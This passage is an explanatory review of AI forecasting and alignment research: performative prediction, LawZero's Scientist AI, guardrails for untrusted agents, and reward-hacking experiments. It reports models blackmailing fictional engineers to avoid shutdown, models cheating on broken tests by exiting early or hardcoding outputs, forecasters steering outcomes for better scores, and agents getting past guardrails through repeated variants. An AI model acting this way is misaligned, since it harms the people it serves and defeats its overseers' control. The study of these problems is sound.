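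Leaks distort training as well as evaluation, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a good score, including finding the answer in a misdated article. Live questions avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet, but a forecast about a live question can change the outcome.

### Contests with human forecasters

By 2026, AI systems had caught up with skilled human forecasters on some measures. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and ForecastBench is the institute's continuously updated forecasting test.

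Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compares improving AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) points to a tougher comparison, the market price. On questions from prediction markets, forecasters receive the current price, so they could repeat it. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for testing so many.

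The clearest AI victory came on 5 September, when a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of people and AI systems had forecast events over four months, and AI systems also took second and fifth place. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang of Texas developed the winning bot, spending under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and a four-month contest can't test forecasts over several years.

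Forecasting bots like these generally use the same large language models as ordinary chatbots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the typical design as a frontier model inside a program that uses prompts, tools and subagents to guide it through a long research process. Some startups also have models from different companies debate a question, or buy data that is not freely available. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the startup Mantic wrote that the most successful tournament systems had used off-the-shelf models that, to its knowledge, nobody had explicitly trained to forecast.

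The contest results are therefore weak evidence for training on accuracy alone. They show that general models, which developers have already rewarded for many other things, can forecast well with good research software. An institution that buys the best available forecasts will probably get them from an agent.

### When a forecast changes the answer

When a question has already been resolved, nothing the model writes can affect the outcome, so training does not reward it for influencing the world. Consequence-invariant training is meant to guarantee this more generally.

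Training on historical data doesn't settle how the model will behave on live questions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this data contains no cases where the model's own predictions affected the outcome, so training neither rewards the model for using its influence nor teaches it to ignore that influence. The data does include people thinking about how others will react to their forecasts, and the model could learn to do the same.

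Training on live questions can directly reward a model for influencing the outcomes it predicts. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,047 new questions a day, stores the model's attempts and calculates rewards once the events resolve. If nobody acts on the forecasts, this is much like training on past questions. But commercial forecasters have customers who may act on them. Mantic's cofounder Toby Shevlane says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the company's forecasts are probably already having a small impact on financial markets, because customers use them in trading decisions.

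Imagine that a bank's depositors read a published forecast of whether the bank will fail. If the forecast is low, they stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it is high, they withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Two forecasts are accurate once people have read them:

| Published forecast | Chance of failure afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
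| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |

Both forecasts are honest, but the second has about a fifth of the expected loss because the panic makes the outcome more certain. A forecaster trained only for accuracy would therefore score better by causing the failure. Across 100 such banks, doing so would cut its expected total loss from 4.75 to 0.99 and raise the expected number of failures from 5 to 99.

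Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome being predicted. A forecast is called a fixed point if it matches the probability that results once the forecast is made. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model choosing among fixed points would favour highly predictable worlds, which are not generally good; they note, for example, that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

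People might refuse to act on a forecast if doing so would lead to a bad outcome, but then the model would score best with forecasts that bring about predictable futures that merely look good to its readers. Refusal can also fail when each person acts alone. A depositor who reads that the bank will fail is better off withdrawing, even though all the depositors would be better off if nobody did.

### Scoring rules that allow for influence

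In the bank example, the forecaster at least reports the true probability, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is unusual. When the chance of an event changes smoothly with the forecast, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point.

Suppose an event would have an 80% chance if the forecaster said 80%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. An honest forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.160. A forecast of 90% raises the true chance to 82% and has a better expected score of 0.154. The score improves because the event is more certain, even though the forecast is 8 points too high.

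Oesterheld and colleagues also use the example of a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. By their formula, forecasting a run with certainty would make its probability 94.6% and give an expected score of 0.054. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% would each score 0.09.

For yes-or-no questions, a different proper scoring rule can make this error as small as desired, provided there is a known limit on how much the forecast influences the outcome. But the rule must penalise errors very unevenly. For example, if raising the forecast by one percentage point moves the true probability by at most half a point, and the tolerated error is 0.01, a small mistake near a probability of two thirds is penalised about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. A model trained with this rule might therefore forecast poorly when the probability is near one half. With three or more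 possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

In simulations with five outcomes, where the forecast's influence on them was chosen at random, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan proposes a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation, but the model also includes audits.

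A more promising approach is to change the training procedure. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast, then updating the probabilities and repeating. This gives the forecaster no credit for moving the outcome. The procedure leads to honest forecasts, though which fixed point it reaches depends on factors such as where training starts.

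In some group-based training, roughly speaking, the model could write many forecasts for each bank, some of 5% and some of 99%, and the developer could publish one at random and score them all on what then happens to the bank. Because training compares these forecasts on the same outcome, it doesn't reward high forecasts for making failure more certain. With the figures above, a model that begins with mostly low forecasts would move towards 5%, and one that begins with mostly high forecasts towards 99%. If the model instead made one forecast per bank and training compared scores across banks, it would move towards 99% from either starting point.

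### Forecasts that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rorke described in 2017, avoids the problem by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. In training, the developer could randomly select 5% of live questions and seal those forecasts until the events resolved. People could read the other 95%, but the developer would train the model only on rewards from the sealed forecasts. At *FutureWorld*'s rate, this would leave about 100 scored forecasts a day.

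A sealed forecast can't start a bank run. If a bank has a 5% chance of failing while the forecast is sealed, a forecast of 0.99 has an expected Brier score of 0.93, so the model has no incentive to predict failure. But sealed forecasts describe a world where nobody reads them. If a bank has a 30% chance of failing when the forecast is unread, publishing "30%" might cause a panic that makes the bank fail, so a forecast that was accurate while sealed could mislead its readers.

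Hubinger and colleagues propose a similar approach for language models, using a prompt that describes people who have committed to ignore the model's output if a certain random number comes up. They are pessimistic about it, partly because the model might predict that a hostile AI had tampered with the random number.

Another difficulty is that other AI systems may make related predictions. If ten investment funds use copies of the same model and one seals its forecast, the other nine may still trade on nearly the same number. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model would probably need to predict a world without any powerful AI, which is a poor fit for forecasts about the present one. Asking only about the past also removes most of the influence, but rules out forecasting.

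*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers conditional forecasts instead. For the bank, a regulator might ask for one probability if withdrawals stay normal and another if they double. Readers could then see how the danger depends on their own behaviour. Current systems may not be good enough at this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

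### Other routes to agency

Even if forecasts can't affect events, training still favours whatever reasoning leads to a better score. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model on a single outcome can produce reasoning that rationalises that outcome. As with other outcome rewards, an overseer can't rely on the written reasoning to reveal whether the model considered its influence on readers. Rewarding good explanations, as Turtel and colleagues' setup allowed, could worsen this problem by teaching the model to write persuasive ones.

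Research tools add actions, such as searches, to each forecasting attempt. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an open model to search for evidence before forecasting. After one pass through about 2,100 questions, the model narrowly beat every frontier model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. This kind of training makes a model more likely to repeat searches that lead to better forecasts, which is useful if they find good evidence, but on resolved questions those can include searches that find leaked answers.

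Tools that can change things are more dangerous. If a live question is whether a software project will fix a bug by Friday, a model that can submit code could fix the bug itself and forecast 100%. Developers can prevent this by limiting the model to a fixed archive of documents, as Chandak and colleagues did, but the model would then miss the latest news.

Adding up rewards over many forecasts gives the model an incentive to plan further ahead. Suppose it assigns an event a 30% chance but forecasts 50%, which raises its expected loss by 0.04. If this misleading forecast changes the world so that ten later events become 90% certain instead of 80%, the expected loss on each falls from 0.16 to 0.09, a total reduction of 0.7. Hubinger and colleagues also note that a model could try to influence which questions people ask it, to get easier ones.

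Scoring each forecast separately and blocking credit between forecasts, as MONA does between steps, removes this incentive from training. A company could bring it back by running several versions of a forecaster on live questions and keeping the one with the best score over the year. If one version scored better because its forecasts made events more predictable, the company would unknowingly select for that influence.

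## Training a predictor with no stake in consequences

A model rewarded for accurate forecasts is still rewarded based on outcomes, and when the questions are about events that are still unfolding, it can be rewarded for influencing those events. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, wants to train a predictor from scratch without rewarding it for anything its answers cause. It calls the design Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the fullest account of how it would work and why they expect it to be safe.

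The design also departs from base models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio said that models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down, a goal he thinks they picked up from human text. He finds this hard to explain by reinforcement learning, since protecting another AI doesn't obviously help the model, but people do protect others like themselves. His inference is plausible but not conclusive, because habits learned for reward can spread to situations where they earn no reward.

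LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, divides agency into affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence. Karnofsky's tool AI mainly limited affordances. Scientist AI would limit both affordances and goal-directedness while allowing intelligence to increase.

### Recording who said what

Suppose a supplement seller's website contains the sentence "Compound C prevents migraines." A base model learns from it that people write such sentences. In Scientist AI, a first stage called contextualisation would turn the sentence into a record of its source that is true even if the compound doesn't prevent migraines: "In March 2025, a supplement seller's website stated that compound C prevents migraines."

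Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. They reserve a "factual syntax" for direct measurements, outputs of executed programs, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. They treat nearly all ordinary text as communication acts, including greetings and statements of taste.

The training data would therefore present a con man's letter as evidence about the con man, and the model would not learn to continue it in his voice. An instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" would appear only as a record that someone wrote those words. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that this should make familiar jailbreaks much less effective, but that the question needs more study.

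Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualisation must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. A developer would probably need a language model to contextualise billions of pages, and any systematic mistakes the model made would become part of the Predictor's evidence.

### Estimating what is true

The next stage trains a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad set of possible explanations of the world and updating them on all the records:

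Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, which could favour explanations with shorter descriptions, and Dₙ is the fixed dataset of n records.

Suppose the prior gives compound C a 20% chance of preventing migraines. A seller would probably claim that it works whether or not it does, say with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.8 if it doesn't. The claim therefore raises the probability only to 22%. If an independent trial then finds a benefit, which it would do with probability 0.8 if the compound works and 0.05 if it doesn't, the probability rises from 22% to 82%. A thousand websites repeating the seller's claim would add little, because they could all have copied it.

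Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a model of the whole world, so Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior and positive otherwise. They plan to reduce this objective by removing inconsistencies in the Predictor's probabilities, such as 40% for "A and B" when A alone gets 30%.

A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question. For compound C, it might propose "the patients knew which pill they were taking". The Predictor, not the Explainer, judges how likely this is. If it gives the statement 25%, and gives the compound a 40% chance of working if the statement is true and 90% if it is false, the average is

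0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775

or about 78%. In practice the system would sample several sets of such statements and average the results. It could also show them to the user as an explanation.

During training, whenever a record says that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor then has to estimate the truth of claims in history or psychology, where the data contains few verified facts.

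"X is true" may not keep its intended meaning in those subjects. Bengio and colleagues argue that one fact can explain many statements by different people in different languages, so learning the fact is the most efficient way to account for the data. But a shared false belief can also explain them. If every doctor in an old archive blames bad air for cholera, "bad air causes cholera" and "doctors believe that bad air causes cholera" account for the archive about equally well. Measurements can distinguish the two, but they are scarcest where the Predictor depends most on what people say. Bengio and colleagues treat the claim that "X is true" keeps its meaning as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent across translations and contradictions.

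Asking whether a claim is true avoids the risk that a text predictor will imitate a hostile AI author, because the question has no author to predict. But a hostile AI could still appear in the Predictor's explanation of where its data came from. Bengio and colleagues reply that questions to the Predictor would reveal such an explanation, which would raise the estimates of harm and make the system more cautious. This reply holds only to the extent that the Predictor's answers match the posterior.

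### Releasing or withholding an answer

Ordinary code, the scaffold, decides what to do with the 78%. It uses the Predictor again as a guardrail, to estimate the chance of a harm that the designers have specified, first if the system releases the answer and then if it doesn't. The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds:

Δ = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the chance of harm with the answer released and p₀ the chance with it withheld. A decrease counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of a number.

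Suppose the harm is that patients become seriously ill after they stop taking their prescribed medicine, and that releasing the answer raises the probability of this harm from 1% to 1.1%. Then Δ is about 0.10. With α set at 0.5, the user receives the 78% answer.

LawZero gives an example in which the scaffold withholds the answer. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing that figure would cause a specified harm. LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm without the answer, but if it were 1%, Δ would be 3.75.

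For rare harms, log-odds measure relative risk, so going from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as going from 1% to 2%. A single threshold could therefore withhold many harmless answers or allow some dangerous ones, depending on the harm. The comparison also assumes that not answering is safe, which may not be true when someone asks about an overdose.

### What training may not use

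Consequence-invariant training means that nothing in training selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers once people use them. This applies to the training objective, parameter updates and the choice of which checkpoint to keep.

| Practice | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| Penalising disagreement with the evidence in a fixed dataset | Yes |
| Training the Predictor to forecast what would follow if it gave a certain answer | Yes |
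| Rewarding answers that users like or that lead to good results | No |
| Penalising answers because they would cause harm | No; the guardrail deals with harm after training |
| Choosing checkpoints by their forecasting errors after deployment | No |
| Adding the observed effects of its answers to the data | Only in a larger dataset for a later training run |
| Training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions | No |

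The ban on choosing checkpoints by their later errors is needed even when the developer only wants the more accurate one, because in the earlier bank example that choice would favour the checkpoint whose forecasts caused panics.

Customers could reintroduce the same pressure. If they switched to the company whose forecasts most often came true, and its rivals copied its design, the market would select predictors by their results even if every company's training code followed the rule. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deployment outcomes from the selection of future Predictors, but a developer can't easily impose that restriction on a market.

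Consequence invariance also has a mathematical definition. Possible futures can be relabelled in a way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as by swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling the Predictor in the same way before an update gives the same result as relabelling it afterwards. A training signal that favoured heads would fail this test.

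One of the paper's examples shows what the symmetry prevents. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and its chance of moving up equals the published forecast, which can be anything from 25% to 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the number without losing accuracy. To steer it towards +5, the predictor would forecast a 75% chance of "up" whenever the number was below 5. But if up and down are mirror images, an invariant Predictor that gives "up" 75% at +3 must give it 25% at −3, which pushes the number away from +5. At 0 it must give 50%. It therefore can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point.

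It could still drive the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection the symmetry gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They also say the property is hard to check from a model's behaviour, and they haven't worked out exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the plain rule.

### Answers that change their own outcome

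The Predictor still has to handle performative prediction, since people may act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an action from outside, whose effects the Predictor can forecast like those of any other action. For a question y with context x, the scaffold looks for a value q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Q is the Predictor's estimate, and "do" means the system sets the released value deliberately, so the value is not evidence about the past.

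In the bank example, 5% and 99% both satisfy the equation. The scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm, and so publishes 5%. This choice is still made for its consequences, but it is now made in code that people can read and dispute, rather than in the network's parameters.

Sometimes no forecast can be right once people have read it. Suppose police patrol a street only if the published chance of a burglary is at least 50%, and the true chance is 10% with patrols and 80% without them. The design lets the scaffold publish the value with the smallest mismatch, which in whole percentages is 49%, although the true chance would then be 80%. Withholding the forecast might be more honest in a case like this.

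### The safety bound

If training reached the posterior exactly, the Predictor would have no errors of its own that could serve a hidden goal. Real training stops short of that, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. Their main theorem is

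P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The factors are defined using bands that group all possible Predictors by similar values of the training objective, or loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, among those that random initialisation could produce. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band.

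For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones up to a thousand times as common, the bound is 10³ × 10⁻⁹, or one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the bound would be 1, which gives no protection.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the same limit applies to the average over all the bands. The theorem is reassuring only if this product is small, and nobody can currently calculate either factor.

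The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on it. If one false generalisation, such as that encouraging replies are always harmless, produced all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction would be close to 1 in 100. A deceptive model's hidden goal could produce thousands of coordinated wrong answers in the same way. Bengio and colleagues reply that the answers would still have to form an unusual pattern, whatever produced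 them. They acknowledge that the argument weakens if a large share of the Predictors with a given loss show such patterns.

Consequence-invariance is their reason for expecting C_bad to be small. Outcome rewards could lead training directly to Predictors that influence events. Without them, training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if those Predictors happened to share a feature that makes networks easier to optimise. This is a good reason to expect C_bad to be smaller than under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish how small.

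Researchers could refute a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band, but finding none would prove little. Randomly initialised networks almost never have low loss, so researchers can't just generate some low-loss networks that way and count the dangerous ones.

### What the argument assumes and excludes

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls it a formal safety case. The formal part is narrower than that suggests:

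| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most C_bad | Proved |
| The exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare with enough training | Proved, if the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior on those questions | Assumed |
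| "X is true" keeps its intended meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| The guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the posterior | Assumed |

The last assumption is needed because releases that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.1, well below the threshold. If the increases added up, 100 answers would raise the log-odds by 10, enough to take the harm's probability from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget for the whole deployment but leave its design to future work.

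The theorem does not cover harm from prediction errors caused by too little data or computing power, so a Predictor that underestimates a new disease because no one has studied it would still count as safe. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, hostile queries, data chosen to produce harmful predictions, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of agents built on a Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues only partly answer the problem of hidden optimisers. The Predictor's parameters might contain a process with its own goal, which never appears in the Explainer's statements. They argue that such a process would either show up in those statements or have to produce the coordinated errors that should be rare under the bound. They admit that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, so this part of the argument depends on the bound and its unknown factors.

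### A guardrail for other companies' agents

LawZero plans to use the Predictor first to check actions proposed by agents that nobody fully trusts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes deploying a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely consequences before the patch goes out. *AI Safety* treats this check as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

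Bengio accepts that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could get past it by finding actions that the guardrail misjudges. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 independent variants has a 63% chance of getting one through. The safety bound doesn't cover this kind of search because it excludes hostile queries. Bengio proposes that the Predictor estimate how reliable its answer is, and that the system reject any action the Predictor can't judge reliably. This would help only if the agent couldn't also find cases where the Predictor was wrongly confident.

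Even if the guardrail has to be about as capable as the agent, the untrusted agent can still be useful, because judging a plan is often easier than finding one. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, too many for a Predictor that only scores statements to go through. An agent can narrow them down to a few worth checking. But the guardrail is then judging plans from a system that may have learned what gets approved, so this setup loses some of the benefit of a predictor with no goals.

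Bengio's longer-term plan is to build the agent from the Predictor itself. The scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. He told 80,000 Hours that he was working on a version with the same kind of guarantees, but the 2026 paper doesn't establish them. Such an agent would still select actions for their results, so its safety would depend on how well people specified both goals.

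### Objections and progress

Most of the detailed outside criticism addresses earlier versions of the proposal. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The Predictor in the newer design only gives probabilities for statements, so it wouldn't suggest this plan unprompted. If a user asked whether building an agent would work, it could still correctly give a high probability, unless the guardrail blocked the answer.

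The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what unless it acts on the world or starts with causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Records of past experiments also help, since they show what happened when someone intervened. The objection is stronger for new science, where the right experiment may not have been run yet. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice of experiments to people or to the scaffold, which could make Scientist AI slower than a system trained to run its own.

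*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines an earlier theorem by Bengio and colleagues about a Bayesian limit on harm, and highlights the theorem's assumption that the true explanation is among those the system considers. The newer argument for accuracy still depends on this assumption. The justification given is that programs and natural language can express any known scientific theory.

The practical objection is that Scientist AI may come too late. In his summary of the interview, host Rob Wiblin reports that Bengio thinks the approach need not cost more than current methods, but that critics doubt a small organisation can keep up with the frontier. The design reuses existing network architectures and raw text, but the Predictor can't start from a pretrained language model, so LawZero would have to pay for its own pretraining.

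LawZero now has more money to attempt this. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, and in September 2026 it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Part of the new funding will pay for computing infrastructure in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

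Bengio and colleagues also suggest a cheaper experiment, in which researchers would fine-tune an existing language model on contextualised data with the new objective and see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely. A good result wouldn't establish the safety bound, since the model would already have learned to imitate people. But the experiment could show whether a network can learn to separate what is true from what people say.

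## Accepting agency and trying to align it

LawZero's first planned product would check agents that other companies build, so even the leading project to build non-agentic AI expects agents to be in wide use. Many researchers conclude that safety work should concentrate on those agents' goals, and the largest developers agree. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer.

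Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has argued for both approaches. He led the work on *Conditioning Predictive Models*. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, he still maintains that purely predictive training produces a predictor and not an agent, and he thinks years of scaling have supported this. But the research he now recommends is mostly about models that developers then train with rewards.

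### The case for working on agents

The main argument for this approach is a forecast that companies will train models to influence the world over long periods. Hubinger writes that such models, for example an AI chief executive, have a lot of economic value. If companies will train them anyway, a safety method that works only for predictors does nothing about the most dangerous systems.

The weakness of this argument is that some of the forecasters work for the companies that are making the forecast come true. Bengio writes that dangerous behaviour results from the path these companies have chosen, and that governance and a different way of training could correct it. But one company changing course would not stop the others, so the forecast remains reasonable unless governments or agreements restrain them all.

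Another argument is that developers have to choose a model's goals even if they avoid reinforcement learning. A base model can portray a con man or a conscientious adviser, and someone has to decide which one users will talk to. On Anthropic's persona selection model, later training selects the character, so developers may as well choose it deliberately.

Current models also behave better than many researchers expected. Hubinger considers most of them "pretty well aligned". He imagines choosing between what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want. He calls it a close decision but would probably pick Claude. This is one researcher's impression of his employer's model, though it comes from an essay about why he remains very worried.

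The methods below try to change what agents would do if nobody stopped them. Companies also monitor and contain their agents in case training fails.

### Training on written principles

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are long public documents about how each company's models should behave. The text affects a model's parameters only if the company turns it into training examples and rewards.

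In 2022 Anthropic described one way to do this, called constitutional AI. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks the answer in each pair that better fits the principles. Developers train the reward model on these choices, as they do on human choices in RLHF.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment adapts the idea to models that reason before answering. A model receives the relevant rules in its prompt and reasons about how they apply to a request. A judge model selects the good examples, and developers fine-tune the model on these with the rules removed from the prompts, so that it learns to recall the rules. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the rules scores the answers.

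Both methods make the goal more explicit than a rater's unexplained preference does, but they still reward whatever a judge accepts. OpenAI's metagaming study points out that a model could get through alignment training by working out what the grader will reward, without reasoning about users' interests or the Model Spec. If it guesses wrong and loses reward, a small correction to its guess may be easier to learn than the intended motive.

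### Teaching reasons and character

Training on good behaviour in conversation doesn't necessarily produce good behaviour in an agent. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe earlier tests in which models from several companies, including the Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, explains that the company's existing alignment training had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents with tools. When the team ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of such misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

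The team then experimented with examples of Claude resisting temptations similar to those in the test. They concluded that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions.

Suppose a model learns from a story in which an AI finds compromising emails about an engineer and doesn't use them. The action fits several rules, such as "never mention affairs", "behave well when the situation looks like a test" and "don't harm people to stay in operation". These rules earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Explaining that the engineer has a right to make the decision without being threatened favours the last rule. The explanation doesn't guarantee that the model acts for that reason, since Howe and Carroll's models wrote principled arguments for choices that training had already instilled.

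Character training tries to settle many such cases at once. Hubinger wants "being an aligned model" to be a stable state that training tends to return to, because some part of any complicated training process will push the model away from alignment. He says that in reinforcement learning the model normally doesn't know what the reward is, so training searches blindly through the behaviours the model can produce. If earlier training has described a suitable character in detail, the search has an obvious place to end up.

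Hubinger bases this hope partly on an experiment in which researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about an AI that exploits flaws in its reward model. The documents listed that AI's habits. When the researchers then trained the model to show some of the habits, it adopted the others too. Developers might similarly train a model on documents about an AI with a good character, train the traits that are easy to check, and get the rest without checking them. A recent experiment on reward hacking shows that this can fail badly.

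### What models learn from permitted cheating

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat during reinforcement learning could become misaligned in unrelated situations. They also reported that telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both findings with an open model and a separate environment built for the paper.

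The experiment used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. The prompt included hints about both tricks. Training used DeepSeek's method and lasted only 24 steps. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

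Jose and Stastny then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model learned that its company was about to install a system for detecting misalignment, and it had material it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by inventing evidence that a human colleague had broken the law. An automated auditor also put the model through 101 varied scenarios, scored on eight kinds of misbehaviour. The overall score averages all ten measures, and higher is worse.

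| Training | Learned to cheat | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tests | Yes | Clear increase; runs scored 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Broken tests, with cheating permitted in the prompt | Yes | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |
| Same environment with the loopholes closed | No | No such increase |
| Documents approving of cheating, then broken tests | Yes | Largest increase; runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 |

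The permission was two sentences in the training prompt, which said that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had used it in supervised training. Their prompts asked for code that worked only on the supplied tests, which kept the model from learning to write such code unasked. They found that a prompt that strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training usually inoculates better during it. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), got similar benefits from adding one system prompt to the training data.

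The persona picture suggests why a change of wording could matter. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to being an honest programmer and 1% to being a cheat, and that the honest programmer would exploit a broken test 1% of the time and the cheat 50%. If training treats a rewarded exploit as evidence about the character, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the cheat from 1% to 34%. If the prompt permits the exploit, the honest programmer might use it 45% of the time and the cheat still 50%, so a rewarded exploit raises the cheat's probability only to 1.1%. These figures are invented and real training is not an exact Bayesian update, but they show how rewarding the same action can affect a model's character differently depending on the prompt.

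Jose and Stastny tried to build the permission into the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair faults. The trained model passed every behavioural test of this belief. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents.

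Such documents can still affect later training. When a different set linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat did start to reason that way about ethics. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association much more easily than break an old one, and pretraining had presumably already linked cheating with bad character. Under Hubinger's plan, a model can therefore describe the desired character convincingly while later rewards push it towards another. Jose and Stastny also cite OpenAI research in which alignment documents raised scores on tests close to the documents' subject matter, but the gains disappeared on more realistic tests or after training on reasoning.

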